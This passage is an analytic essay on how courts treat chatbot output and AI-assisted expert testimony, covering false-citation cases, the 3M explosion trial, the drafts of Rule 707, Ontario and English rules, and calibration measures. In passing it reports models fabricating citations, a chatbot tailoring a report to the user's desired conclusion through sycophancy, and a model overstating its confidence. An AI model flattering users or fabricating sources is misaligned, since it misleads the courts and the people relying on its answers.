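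Defendants in a San Francisco copyright suit raised this objection in 2026. The suit was partly about whether an AI model had memorised copyrighted works. The defendants argued that one proposed witness was not an expert because he had merely prompted ChatGPT on that subject and parroted its output, as Mealey's reported in *Mosaic Copyright Defendants* (2026). If they described his work accurately, they were right to object, because ChatGPT has no special access to what another company's model has memorised.

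An expert could legitimately investigate memorisation by experimenting on the model in dispute. She might give it the first half of a page from a novel, see whether it produces the second half word for word, and repeat this with hundreds of pages. She would be using the model's output as data, so the jury would not need to believe that any of it was true. She would use her own knowledge to choose the pages and to judge how close a match is too close for coincidence. In the crane case, too, the engineer could safely testify about an experiment on the model, such as how its diagnosis changes when she adds the load records. It would be less safe for her to rely on the model's diagnosis as grounds for testifying that the hook corroded.

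Courts have also excluded experts who could not explain their software. *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion* (Dyer, Karim and Park, 2025) describes *Jackson v. Nuvasive* (2025), in which a damages expert used two commercial tools to value eight patents. One tool scored each patent's importance, but the expert could not explain how it calculated the scores, and it had apparently named the wrong owner for some of the patents. He understood the other tool, an "AI-powered" product that calculated a patent's competitive impact, but he had weighted its inputs equally without a reason, and the judge doubted that some of them, such as the number of inventors, had much to do with a patent's value. The court excluded his testimony over his use of both tools.

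### A query made after the report

In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), the court did not exclude an expert who had used ChatGPT. The head of an axe had come off its handle and injured the plaintiff's nose and eye. The plaintiff's expert blamed weak adhesive and proposed securing the head with a pin through the head and handle. After finishing his report, he asked ChatGPT for the best way to secure a hammer head to a handle, and the answer was consistent with his opinion.

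The seller argued that the expert's use of ChatGPT made his testimony unreliable. Cooper, Harmon and Donato (2025), in *EDNY Allows Expert’s Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design*, report that the federal judge in New York held a hearing and disagreed. The expert had based his opinion on decades of experience in manufacturing and engineering, and had used ChatGPT only to "confirm what he had already opined". The judge saw "little risk" that the chatbot had impaired the expert's judgement. The seller also attacked the expert's qualifications because he had no engineering degree and had worked on power tools, but the judge found that he met the "modest standards" for an expert.

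The ruling is sensible but narrow. The judge admitted the opinion because it did not depend on ChatGPT, and he did not find that ChatGPT gives reliable answers about how to build an axe. The decision therefore would not help an expert whose opinion did depend on ChatGPT. It also leaves open how much weight a confirming answer deserves. The expert in this case asked about a hammer, not an axe. An expert may also ignore unwelcome answers and mention only those that agree with him, which would give the jury a misleading impression of support.

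The engineer can still guard against the model's influence by examining the hook and saving a dated copy of her findings before she consults the model. If she reads "corrosion" first, she may notice the pits and pay less attention to the dimples, and she may sincerely believe afterwards that the opinion is entirely her own. If she consults the model after her examination, she should report its answer whether or not it agrees with her. A contrary answer would be a reason to look again, as a colleague's disagreement would be.

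### False citations

Experts who have got into trouble over AI have usually done so for citing articles that do not exist. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), Minnesota was defending a law against deepfakes intended to harm candidates or influence elections. Its attorney general filed a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor with expertise in AI and misinformation, who had drafted it with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The declaration cited two academic articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third, as Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* recounts.

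The state apologised and asked to file a corrected version. Judge Laura Provinzino refused and excluded the expert's declaration, writing that his citation of false sources "shatters his credibility with this court" (quoted in Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief*). She objected to his letting AI replace his own judgement, not to his using it for research. She suggested that lawyers may now have to ask their experts whether they used AI and how they checked the results.

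A few months later, in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* (2025), the judge imposed a milder penalty. Music publishers and Anthropic disputed how large a sample of prompts and outputs the company should hand over. Anthropic's side had used the company's own model, Claude, to format the citations in an expert's declaration. One citation had a false title and listed authors who had never worked together, although its link led to a real article. The judge called the mistake "a plain and simple AI hallucination" and doubted that anyone had checked properly. But she struck only the paragraph containing it, though she noted that the error damaged the credibility of the whole declaration.

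The difference between the two outcomes is reasonable. A reader could follow Anthropic's link and check whether the article supported the expert, but two of the articles Hancock cited did not exist. Exclusion was still a severe penalty for Minnesota, because the false citations did not show that Hancock was wrong about deepfakes, and he may well have been able to find real articles making the same points. Judges who refuse to allow corrections presumably want experts to check their sources before filing, and experts would have little reason to do so if they could always fix errors after an opponent found them.

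In August 2026 an expert's false citations ended a case, *LeDoux v. Outliers*. A US Army nurse had sued the supplement maker Thesis Nootropics, claiming that its products contained amphetamines, according to Law360's *Bot Errors Doom Expert's Credibility In Tainted-Supplement Suit*. The company asked the federal court in Tacoma, Washington, for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when one side lacks enough evidence to go before a jury. The nurse's lawyer responded with an expert report that cited several articles that did not exist. The court held that the false citations made the expert's opinions inherently unreliable under Rule 702, and excluded them. Without the expert, the nurse did not have enough evidence, and the court dismissed her claims for good.

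NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI 'Hallucinated' Citations* explains that the court had already sanctioned the nurse's lawyer in July for dozens of false or inaccurate citations in her own filings. The lawyer conceded that she had helped prepare the expert reports and that the false citations came from two AI tools, which she said she did not understand how to use. The experts had apparently not checked the citations. This is more serious than a wrong footnote because the court can't be sure whether the report contains the expert's opinion or the lawyer's.

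*LeDoux* also goes further than *Kohls* by treating false citations as a failure of reliability under Rule 702, not just a reason to distrust the witness. That makes sense when an opinion rests on published research, as a toxicologist's often does, because a missing article is missing data under requirement (b). It would make less sense for an engineer who measured the pits in the hook herself but used a chatbot that got a textbook's title wrong, because her measurements and reasoning would stand without the reference.

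Experts can do as much damage without inventing a source. Dyer and colleagues describe *Khoury v. Intermountain Health Care*, a Utah suit over charges to Medicare and Medicaid, in which the plaintiff's expert admitted at his deposition (questioning under oath before trial) that ChatGPT had helped draft his report. The report apparently contained many misquotations. The plaintiff's side said it had not known and asked to replace him. The case ended in an unopposed dismissal before the court ruled on the request.

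### "Show how 3M is 0% at fault"

Jurors in a 2026 Houston trial saw in unusual detail how an expert had used a chatbot. In January 2020 an explosion at the Watson Grinding factory killed three people and wrecked homes nearby. Federal investigators found that propylene, a flammable gas, had leaked from a hose and ignited when an employee turned on a light. Victims sued 3M, claiming that it had failed to service the factory's gas detection system properly, and 3M blamed Watson Grinding.

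3M hired Josh Autenrieth of Knighthawk Engineering to write a report. Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* says he charged $475 an hour, for a total of $90,000, and that the report was 30 pages long. During Autenrieth's deposition, one of the victims' lawyers found a five-page document called a "citation overlay" that looked machine-written. The lawyers paused the deposition for three hours while Autenrieth collected his 350 pages of ChatGPT records.

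*Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Autenrieth asked ChatGPT for "an exceptional expert witness report" that would defend 3M's standard of care and "show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion". He also asked it to show that his background suited him to give this opinion. On another occasion he uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked, "what am I looking at?" A jury could easily take that question to mean that he didn't recognize the equipment, though he might have been testing the program.

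3M tried to withdraw Autenrieth as its expert, so the victims' lawyers called him themselves. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* reports that the lawyers claimed ChatGPT had produced more than 80% of his report. According to Irish Legal News' *US*, Autenrieth accepted on the stand that ChatGPT had written most of it, but defended his credentials.

The expert's credentials do not fix the problem with his prompt. A model asked to show that 3M was 0% at fault will probably produce an argument for that conclusion, whether or not it is true. An argument that the model would have produced either way gives a jury no reason to believe its conclusion. He could have asked instead what caused the explosion and whether the detection system contributed. The reply might have been informative, but he would still have had to check it against the physical evidence.

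In August 2026 the jury awarded 24 plaintiffs $61.5 million and found 3M 30% responsible, according to *Harris County Jury Awards $61.5 Million to Survivors of Watson Grinding Explosion* (2026), a release by the plaintiffs' lawyers, Arnold & Itkin. 3M denies responsibility and plans to appeal.

The chat logs must have embarrassed 3M, but this verdict alone cannot show how much they influenced the jury. Other juries have heard claims about the same explosion and disagreed with one another. In May 2026 a Houston jury found 3M not responsible in a case brought by businesses and property owners (Martínez (2026), in *Jury Says 3M Not Liable In Texas Explosion*). Plagiarism Today mentions two other verdicts that held 3M partly responsible.

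Some experts wrote what their clients wanted long before chatbots existed. An opinion piece by The Point (2026) observes that Autenrieth's request existed in writing only because its reader was a machine. A human expert can pick up what a client wants from a tone of voice, but a chatbot user has to type it. The logs may therefore have revealed a problem that AI did not create. Models make the problem worse, apparently because they tend to please the user, a tendency researchers have measured. If Autenrieth had asked a junior engineer to prove 0% fault, the engineer might have refused or asked about the hose.

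England and Canada deal with partisan experts more directly than the United States does. Under English civil procedure, an expert's duty to help the court overrides any obligation to the party paying them. In *White Burgess v. Abbott and Haliburton* (2015), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a judge should exclude an expert who is unable or unwilling to give fair, objective and non-partisan evidence. American judges mostly leave bias to cross-examination. A prompt that dictates the conclusion would be strong evidence of partisanship under the Canadian test, and in an American court it is at least a good reason to ask whether the expert applied any method.

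In May 2026 a magistrate judge in Connecticut ordered an environmental group that is suing Shell to give the company the AI prompts its expert, Naomi Oreskes, used to prepare her report. In *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026), Mayer Brown says it believes this was the first federal decision to treat an expert's prompts as part of a method that the other side may examine. The order is on hold while the district court considers the group's objection.

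Federal civil procedure protects drafts of an expert's report so that experts can revise without worrying that an opponent will quote the sentences they cut. That protection is a reasonable argument against making experts disclose their chatbot logs, because a long session can look a lot like drafting. But asking a chatbot to shorten a paragraph differs from asking it what caused an explosion. A court could protect the first request and order disclosure of the second, though someone would have to read the whole log to separate them. An engineer who expects to testify should keep everything and assume that the other side will read it.

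### Who formed the opinion, and who can defend it

The courts in these cases asked whether a human expert had formed the opinion and could defend it. The axe expert could defend his opinion because he had finished his report before he opened ChatGPT. The expert in *Jackson* could not explain his scores, and the expert in *LeDoux* cited several articles that did not exist. None of the rulings decided whether a language model can work out why an axe breaks or a factory explodes.

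This approach spares judges from evaluating a constantly changing technology, and it catches most careless work. An honest engineer can also meet its requirements easily. She examines the hook, writes down what she found, and can explain the marks on the steel to the jury without mentioning a model.

But it could exclude good evidence. Suppose the hook has been scrapped and only photographs remain. Three engineers study them and can't tell whether corrosion or overloading made the hook fail. In a fair test, a model was right about 196 of 200 comparable hooks, using photographs of the same quality, although nobody can explain which features of the photographs it responds to. An engineer who relied on the model could not defend the diagnosis the way the axe expert defended his pin, but she would have a better basis for her opinion than if she relied on her own reading of the photographs.

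In a case like that, the experts should be able to defend the opinion by defending the test. An expert on the model could explain how the tester chose the 200 hooks, which four the model got wrong, and why this hook belongs in the same group. The engineer could explain what corrosion would have done to the steel and whether anything in the records contradicts the diagnosis. Neither would need to trace the calculation inside the model. *Jackson* does not clearly rule this out, even though the judge there criticised an expert for not knowing how a tool worked. That tool scored the importance of patents, and nobody can look up a patent's true importance to check a score, so nothing supported the score without an explanation. A laboratory can determine why a hook broke, so the model's diagnoses can be checked.

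The servicing firm's lawyer should then be able to question both experts and run the model on other hooks. If the owner offers only the engineer, and she can tell the jury only that the model is usually right, the judge should exclude her opinion even if the model is excellent. The owner has to prove that the model is reliable, and the engineer would be asking the court to take her word for it.

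## Offering the statement without an expert

Hiring an engineer and a second expert to test the model would cost the crane owner far more than printing the answer. The owner's lawyer might hire neither and have the paralegal who typed the prompt repeat the model's answer to the jury. Rule 702 applies to "a witness who is qualified as an expert". Neither the paralegal nor the printout is such a witness, so the lawyer could argue that nobody has to prove the model reliable.

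A judge might reject that argument and treat the printout as expert testimony. But Furman concedes that Rule 702 is "not clearly applicable" to AI output offered without an expert, either through a lay witness or directly with only a certificate of authenticity. The owner could then face less scrutiny for offering the model's answer with less support, which gives every party a reason not to call an expert. The federal rules committee drafted proposed Rule 707 to close this gap but has not adopted it.

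### The two drafts of Rule 707

The committee began studying AI evidence in October 2023, according to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*. A year later it agreed to draft rules, on the principle that AI output should meet the same standards as an expert (Law360, *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules*, 2024). It decided against amending Rule 702 because that rule had just changed in 2023 and a clause about machines would fit poorly in a rule about experts of every kind.

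The text published in August 2025 had two sentences. Mondaq's *New Evidence Rule 707 Would Set Standards for AI-Generated Courtroom Evidence* quotes the main one, which covers machine-generated evidence that "would be subject to Rule 702 if testified to by a witness". The committee rewrote the text in May 2026, after two hearings and more than 70 written comments.

| | August 2025 text | May 2026 redraft |
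|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated evidence" equivalent to expert testimony | A "product of artificial intelligence" equivalent to expert testimony |
| What the proponent must show | The four requirements of Rule 702, by cross-reference | The same four requirements, written out |
| Expert | Not mentioned as a condition | Ordinarily required, with other proof allowed "in exceptional circumstances" |
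| Notice to the other side | None | Reasonable notice, as a condition of admission |
| Exemption | Simple scientific instruments | Facts that a court may judicially notice |
| Definition | None | The definition of AI in a 2020 federal statute |

Both versions would cover the crane answer, since a metallurgist who gave the same diagnosis would have to satisfy Rule 702. They wouldn't cover a chat log that an injured worker offers to show what a chatbot told him, because he isn't using the log to prove that the chatbot was right.

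Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, but the replacement, "artificial intelligence", also causes problems. The statute defines it as a machine-based system that can, for objectives that people set, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A household thermostat fits that definition, and the redraft drops the exemption for simple instruments, so judges would have to use common sense to exclude thermostats. Lawyers could also argue at length about whether a DNA program built on conventional statistics counts as AI.

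Law360 reports that Roth had suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead. That wording seems better because it depends on what a party asks the jury to believe rather than how an engineer would classify the software. A coding error in an ordinary program can mislead a jury as badly as a language model's mistake.

The judicial notice clause also needs work. The draft text exempts *facts* that a court may notice, but the accompanying note describes an exemption for an AI process whose *reliability* a court may notice. Suppose a judge is willing to take judicial notice that satellite navigation is reliable. The note would exempt a navigation record of one truck's position on one night, but the draft text might not, because that position is not a fact that everyone knows. The note's version is more practical. Neither version helps the crane owner, because people can reasonably dispute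 how well a chatbot diagnoses hooks.

The clause on experts makes the biggest change, ordinarily requiring the proponent to provide an expert "to explain how the system of artificial intelligence ...". Oddly, that expert might speak only to the judge. Once the judge admitted the output, the owner could present it to the jury without calling the expert again, and the servicing firm's lawyer would have nobody to question. The draft note acknowledges the problem and suggests that the judge warn jurors about machine error. It would be simpler to make the expert available at trial whenever the opponent asks.

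The notice clause requires a "fair opportunity" to meet the evidence but doesn't set a number of days. For a language model, fairness should depend on how long the other side needs to test it. A week might be enough for the firm to rerun the prompt with the load records added, but not to collect other broken hooks and find out how often the model is wrong.

### What a judge would examine

The draft note, written with many kinds of AI in mind, lists matters that a judge would usually consider. A general-purpose chatbot does badly on some of these matters and surprisingly well on others.

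The list begins with the inputs, particularly whether the training data represent "the population involved in the case at hand". That question is sensible for facial recognition, where a program trained mostly on white faces may misidentify Black suspects, but it is much harder to answer for a chatbot. The companies that build the leading models don't publish their training data. Even with a complete inventory, a judge couldn't tell whether a model can read a fracture in a crane hook, since it might have learned how from photographs of bolts and axles without ever encountering a hook. The model's results on real hooks would be better evidence than the inventory.

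A chatbot's inputs also include the prompt, which the note never mentions. This is a serious omission because a chatbot's answer can change with the question. A judge applying the draft should read "inputs" to include the prompt, the attached records and whatever the lawyer left out.

The crane printout fails on the next point, validation "in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case at hand". A breath tester has one job, and its maker can test it at that job before selling it, but nobody can validate a chatbot for every question a user might type. The note also warns of "function creep", the use of a system for purposes its makers did not intend, but a general-purpose chatbot has no fixed purpose to depart from. Whoever wants to use the answer in court must therefore do the validation, which for the owner means paying for something like the test on 200 hooks.

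The owner can keep good records by saving the prompts and every run. Reproducing the output, which the note also mentions, depends partly on the AI company, which may withdraw the model before trial.

Independent evaluation is the chatbot's strongest point. Under the note, the judge would ask whether opponents and outside researchers can get access to the system, for example through research licences. Some makers of forensic software have restricted who may test it, but the servicing firm can subscribe to the same chatbot and test it right away. But as a subscriber, the firm will probably not see the system prompt, and outside evaluations of the model's general abilities are little evidence of its skill with hooks.

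Finally, the judge would consider whether the opponent has received information comparable to what a human expert would disclose. In a federal civil case, a hired expert's report must include every opinion and its basis, along with the expert's qualifications, recent testimony and pay. A fair equivalent for a model would be the full saved record of its runs and any tests of its accuracy on similar tasks. The AI company holds much of the remaining information and isn't a party to the lawsuit, so the owner may be unable to produce it. The missing information should still count against the owner, who chose to rely on another company's secret system when a metallurgist was available.

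### Systems that nobody can explain

The draft note says that when nobody can explain how a system reached a result, the judge should "in most cases" find that the proponent has not shown the system's method to be reliable. It attributes the difficulty to machines that have learned to program themselves. Language models don't quite do that, since developers write the training procedure that sets a model's billions of numbers. But no one can read those numbers as reasons, so a court faces much the same difficulty.

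The note lets a proponent overcome this problem by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by showing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. Without that option, the note would exclude nearly every statement by a language model. The note compares the unexplained system to an expert who relies mainly on experience. Courts already accept testimony from such experts, such as an engineer who may not be able to put into words everything she notices in a fracture.

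A judge would have to read the error rate carefully. Suppose a model correctly diagnoses 196 of 200 broken hooks, an error rate of 2%. If only eight of the 200 broke from corrosion, the model could have identified all eight and also blamed corrosion for four hooks that broke from something else. The owner's lawyer could truthfully cite the 2% error rate, even though four of the model's twelve corrosion diagnoses were wrong.

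| Actual cause | Model's answer: corrosion | Model's answer: another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Corrosion | 8 | 0 |
| Another cause | 4 | 188 |

Even if the tester chose the hooks fairly, the measured error rate could be off by chance. Four errors in 200 are compatible with a true error rate of about 1% to 5% (Wilson interval). The mix of causes in the test may also differ from the mix among hooks that end up in lawsuits. A judge should therefore ask for the whole table, not just the headline figure.

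### Whether a study can replace an expert

Commenters on the August 2025 text disagreed over whether a party should ever be able to introduce AI evidence without an expert. Furman reports that some wanted to require an expert every time. Others thought that unbiased validation tests could be enough, or that AI might one day validate itself, which would make a strict requirement obsolete. The redraft is a compromise, and its note gives "convincing validation tests and objective studies indicating a low rate of error" as an example of other proof that might be enough.

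The case for allowing studies is strongest for a standard tool that does one narrow task. If independent laboratories have tested the same version of a program thousands of times, an expert who repeats their figures adds little but expense, which would burden poorer litigants most. Yet a tool like that would probably appear in court every week, so it is hard to see why its use would be an "exceptional" circumstance under the redraft.

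The expert requirement makes sense for a chatbot, though. A study of 200 hooks cannot show that the hook in this case resembles them, that the photographs are good enough, or that the lawyer gave the model all the important information. Someone with relevant knowledge has to address those points and answer questions about them. A model's assurance that its own answer is reliable is another statement that needs support. A second model might be a useful check, but only if someone had measured how often the two make the same mistake.

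### The argument over whether to have a rule

The American Bar Association opposes Rule 707 as redundant because the existing rules on experts already deal with sophisticated computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Justice Department took a similar view and thought the proposal addressed speculative future needs, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

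Rule 702's text is about witnesses, so a party offering a printout without an expert has every reason to argue that the rule doesn't apply. A separate rule for printouts would be redundant if every judge agreed that Rule 702 covers them, but it might still be worth having if only most judges would apply Rule 702 anyway.

Other critics fear that the rule would do harm. In *Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation, which promotes free enterprise and limited government, urged the committee to reject the August 2025 text, arguing that it would let in more unreliable evidence. Lawyers for Civil Justice, which speaks for corporations and the lawyers who defend them, called the text a "pathway for admission". The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers repeats that phrase in its *Comments on Proposed Amendments to Federal Rule of Evidence 707* (2026).

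Roth's reply, that lawyers can already offer such evidence, understates this objection. Perhaps few lawyers now think of offering a chatbot's opinion without an expert. A federal rule with a procedure for this could give them the idea, and could persuade a hesitant judge that the practice is respectable. But these critics were attacking the August 2025 text. The redraft normally requires an expert and, according to its note, is not meant to encourage AI evidence in place of live experts. The objection is now much weaker, though judges could find "exceptional circumstances" more often as they get used to AI.

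The American Association for Justice's *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence* (2026) raises a different concern, that courts might apply the August 2025 text more broadly than the committee intended. The association represents trial lawyers, many of whom sue on behalf of injured people. If a judge applied the rule to every device with a chip in it, one of their clients with a modest claim might need an expert to introduce the speed recorded by a car. The concern remains because of the redraft's thermostat problem.

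In *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*, the American College of Trial Lawyers (ACTL) supports the proposed rule because it wants to stop parties from using AI to bypass the safeguards that apply to human experts. The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that the problem already exists, especially in criminal cases. Published opinions would be least likely to reveal it in those cases because most American defendants plead guilty, so a facial recognition match may help convict someone without a judge ruling on whether the program works.

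The ACLU and the criminal defence lawyers both want to protect defendants from bad machine evidence, but they weigh the rule's risks very differently. They disagree largely about what judges would do without the rule. A rule that describes how to admit machine opinions is dangerous if judges would otherwise exclude them, but it protects defendants if judges would otherwise admit them with little scrutiny. Nobody has good figures on which is more common.

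Some supporters of regulation argued, in written testimony published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, that judges should not have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that suit algorithms, and that the committee should write standards for machines directly. The committee's reporter had already warned, in an October 2025 memorandum, that it would be confusing for a court to assess the machine under one rule and the expert who relied on it under another. The reporter's position is stronger. If the crane owner could choose between two tests by deciding whether to call the engineer, lawyers would choose the easier one. The list in the draft note also already provides much of the translation that the testimony did not want to leave to judges.

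### The October 2026 meeting

The committee finished the redraft on 7 May 2026 and decided not to publish it for comment. Judge James Dever, who chairs the committee above it, had suggested first showing the draft to technologists and lawyers who work on AI. Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*, called this a dramatic delay.

The committee met in Boston on 15 October. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes the purpose of the event as deciding whether Rule 707 and the separate draft rule on deepfakes were needed at all. The meeting opened with deepfakes. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, reports that Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, did not expect that any scientific method would be able to detect AI images in the future. International Business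 Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026) also covered the warnings.

Against that stood a survey of federal judges. Of the 931 who responded, only 15 had seen a litigant challenge a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake. The survey measured challenges and not fakes, and it did not measure how often parties offer AI opinions without an expert, so it is weak evidence for shelving Rule 707. Brinsa gives an example of what court records can miss. An informant's fabricated recording led to a federal indictment in Texas, and the rule-makers learned of it only because a judge mentioned it in a survey response. (Nobody has established that AI produced the recording.)

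Brinsa reports no decision on Rule 707 at the meeting, and the rule remains a draft. Law360 says the project stalled because of worries about burdening litigators, the slow pace of rule-making and the difficulty of defining AI. The committee's parent body next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Appellate Rules Committee Sets October Hybrid Meeting Date*.

Even if the committee changed its mind, a rule could not take effect soon. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest date more than three years away. The redraft needs a new round of public comment, which usually starts in August and lasts six months. Two committees, the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court must then approve it, after which Congress has until 1 December to block it. If the committee settled on a text in spring 2027, the rule could take effect on 1 December 2029.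 AI companies will have replaced today's models several times by then, so it makes sense to keep the rule general and leave the details to the committee note.

Judges who are offered a printout before then can hold that a party may not avoid Rule 702 by leaving out the expert, or they can exclude the printout under Rule 403 because jurors cannot tell how much weight to give a confidently worded answer from an untested model. They can also ask the questions listed in the draft note, although it isn't law.

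### Ontario

Ontario has moved faster and made the prompt a central issue. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) describes draft rules from a committee chaired by Justice Peter Lauwers of the province's Court of Appeal. The committee has sent the draft rules to the attorney general, and Lauwers expected revised wording in November 2026.

When a party acknowledges that AI produced its evidence, the judge could require the party to identify the system, the training data, and the inputs and prompts, and to provide proof that the system is valid and reliable. The judge would pay particular attention to unrepresentative samples and to discrimination that Ontario's Human Rights Code prohibits. Undisclosed AI content would be presumptively inadmissible.

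Lauwers uses an employment dispute to show how a prompt's wording can skew the answer. Asking a model to compare a worker's productivity with that of colleagues may produce a very different answer from asking it to compare the worker's *lack* of productivity. But a prompt can reveal a lawyer's strategy, and may be covered by solicitor-client privilege, which keeps communications between lawyer and client confidential. The draft therefore gives the opponent no automatic right to see the prompt, though the judge may refuse to admit the evidence if the party offering it keeps the prompt secret.

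That is a sensible way to handle the conflict, provided judges use the power. The crane owner may keep the prompt and any runs that gave a different answer private, but should have to disclose them if the owner puts the answer before the court.

Ontario's approach leaves more to the judge than the American redraft does, but it penalizes concealment more harshly. Wilbur mentions no presumption that an expert must explain the system. Under the American drafts, a party who passed off a model's analysis as a person's work would face a special inquiry only after the opponent produced evidence of fabrication, and would then need to show that the item was probably authentic. Ontario's presumption gives a party a much clearer reason to disclose at the start that it used AI. The Canadian Judicial Council has also issued guidance to judges on digital evidence, but Lee explains in *What the Canadian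 Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (2026) that the guidance applies existing law and is not binding.

### The American states

States can write their own evidence rules, and some acted before the federal committee finished. In January 2025, the Utah Supreme Court Advisory Committee on the Rules of Evidence (2025) listed a state Rule 707 and changes to the state's Rule 901 as "in draft", seven months before the federal draft went out for public comment.

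A stricter bill, introduced in New York's 2023–24 legislative session, would have excluded evidence created by AI unless other admissible evidence substantially supported it and the proponent proved that this use of AI was reliable and accurate. Requiring outside support protects people from a verdict based on a chatbot alone. But it would admit the model's answer about the crane only when the owner already had good evidence of corrosion and so hardly needed the model. If the hook were gone and a well-tested model's answer were the best remaining evidence, the jury would not hear it.

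### England

English civil procedure has a gap much like the American one. Under Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules, a party needs the court's permission to rely on expert evidence, but the rules define an expert as a *person* instructed to provide it. A lawyer with a printout of a model's statement could argue that the permission rule doesn't apply because no such person exists. The gap matters less in England because judges decide almost all civil trials without a jury. The judge can exclude the printout even if it is admissible, or can read it, ask what supports it and give it no weight.

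Criminal courts face a greater danger. A 1984 Act required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly before they relied on its records. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, and courts again presumed that a computer was working unless someone gave them reason to doubt it. Over the following years, prosecutors used figures from the Post Office's faulty Horizon accounting system to convict hundreds of sub-postmasters over money that had often never gone missing. The defendants could rarely challenge the presumption because the Post Office and its supplier held the information about Horizon's faults. Parliament quashed most of the convictions in 2024, and in January 2025 the government asked for views on changing the law.

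Horizon is a strong argument for making the proponent prove reliability, as Rule 707 would. The English presumption that a computer was working properly would suit a language model even less than it suited an accounting system. When Horizon showed a false shortfall, it had malfunctioned, but a language model may be running normally when it invents a birthday. Showing that the model was working properly would therefore give a court no reason to believe its answer.

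## Measuring whether stated confidence matches accuracy

The crane printout gives corrosion as the cause and adds "90% confident". To find out how reliable that figure is, someone has to give the same model many questions with known answers, record the percentage it gives for each answer, and count how many answers are right.

### A test of 1,000 questions

Suppose a tester asks a model why 1,000 metal parts broke, and the model attaches one of three percentages to each answer.

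| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| 70% | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| 50% | 300 | 120 | 40% |

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, here 650 of 1,000, or 65%. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. The model is well calibrated at 70% confidence but overconfident at 90% and 50%. On questions like these, 80% of the answers it gave with 90% confidence were right.

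The most common summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester groups the answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_g ÷ N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Here *n_g* is the number of answers in group *g*, and *N* is the total. The example gives 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.07, so stated confidence differs from accuracy by seven percentage points on average. The ECE does not show the direction of the error, so a model that was underconfident by seven points would also score 0.07. It also depends on how the tester forms the groups, because in a wide group overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others.

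The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (p − y)²

A perfect Brier score is 0. A wrong answer scores 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.25 at 50%. The 1,000 answers in the example average 0.206. A model gets its best expected score by stating the true probability that its answer is right, so exaggerating its confidence does not improve that score.

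### Why calibration is not enough

Suppose 30% of the broken hooks in a laboratory's files failed from corrosion. A program that ignores the photographs and outputs "30% chance of corrosion" for every hook is perfectly calibrated on those files, but it gives no help in telling a corroded hook from an overloaded one. The same can happen with the 1,000 questions. A model that always states its overall accuracy has an ECE of zero but cannot separate its right answers from its wrong ones, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out.

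The Brier score partly detects this. A model that attached 65% to all 1,000 answers would score about 0.228, worse than the overconfident model's 0.206. AUROC more directly measures how well a model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for a model that always gives the same percentage and 1 for one that ranks its answers perfectly. The overconfident model scores about 0.69.

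A model's percentages can be badly wrong even when they help predict which problems it will solve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose unsolved problems in geometric analysis and estimate its chance of solving each one. On the 87 problems that were suitable for the test, its estimates averaged 62%, but it solved nine, or 10%. It did better on the problems it was more confident about, solving 4 of the 17 to which it had given at least 75% and 5 of the other 70. The AUROC, which measures how well the estimates ranked solved problems above unsolved ones, was 0.714, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

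The selection probably caused part of the overconfidence. The model kept only problems it rated at 50% or more, and a list chosen that way will include many overestimates. A lawyer who searches a case file for the questions on which a model is most confident would create the same bias.

If a model tends to give higher percentages to the answers that are more likely to be right, a tester can correct the percentages. In the example, reading 90% as 80% and 50% as 40% would lower the Brier score to 0.199. If the model gave every answer the same percentage, no correction could show which answers were more likely to be right.

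### How far the answer should move a jury

Jurors need to know how much more likely the model's answer makes corrosion. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of getting that answer if corrosion was the cause, divided by the probability of getting it if something else was.

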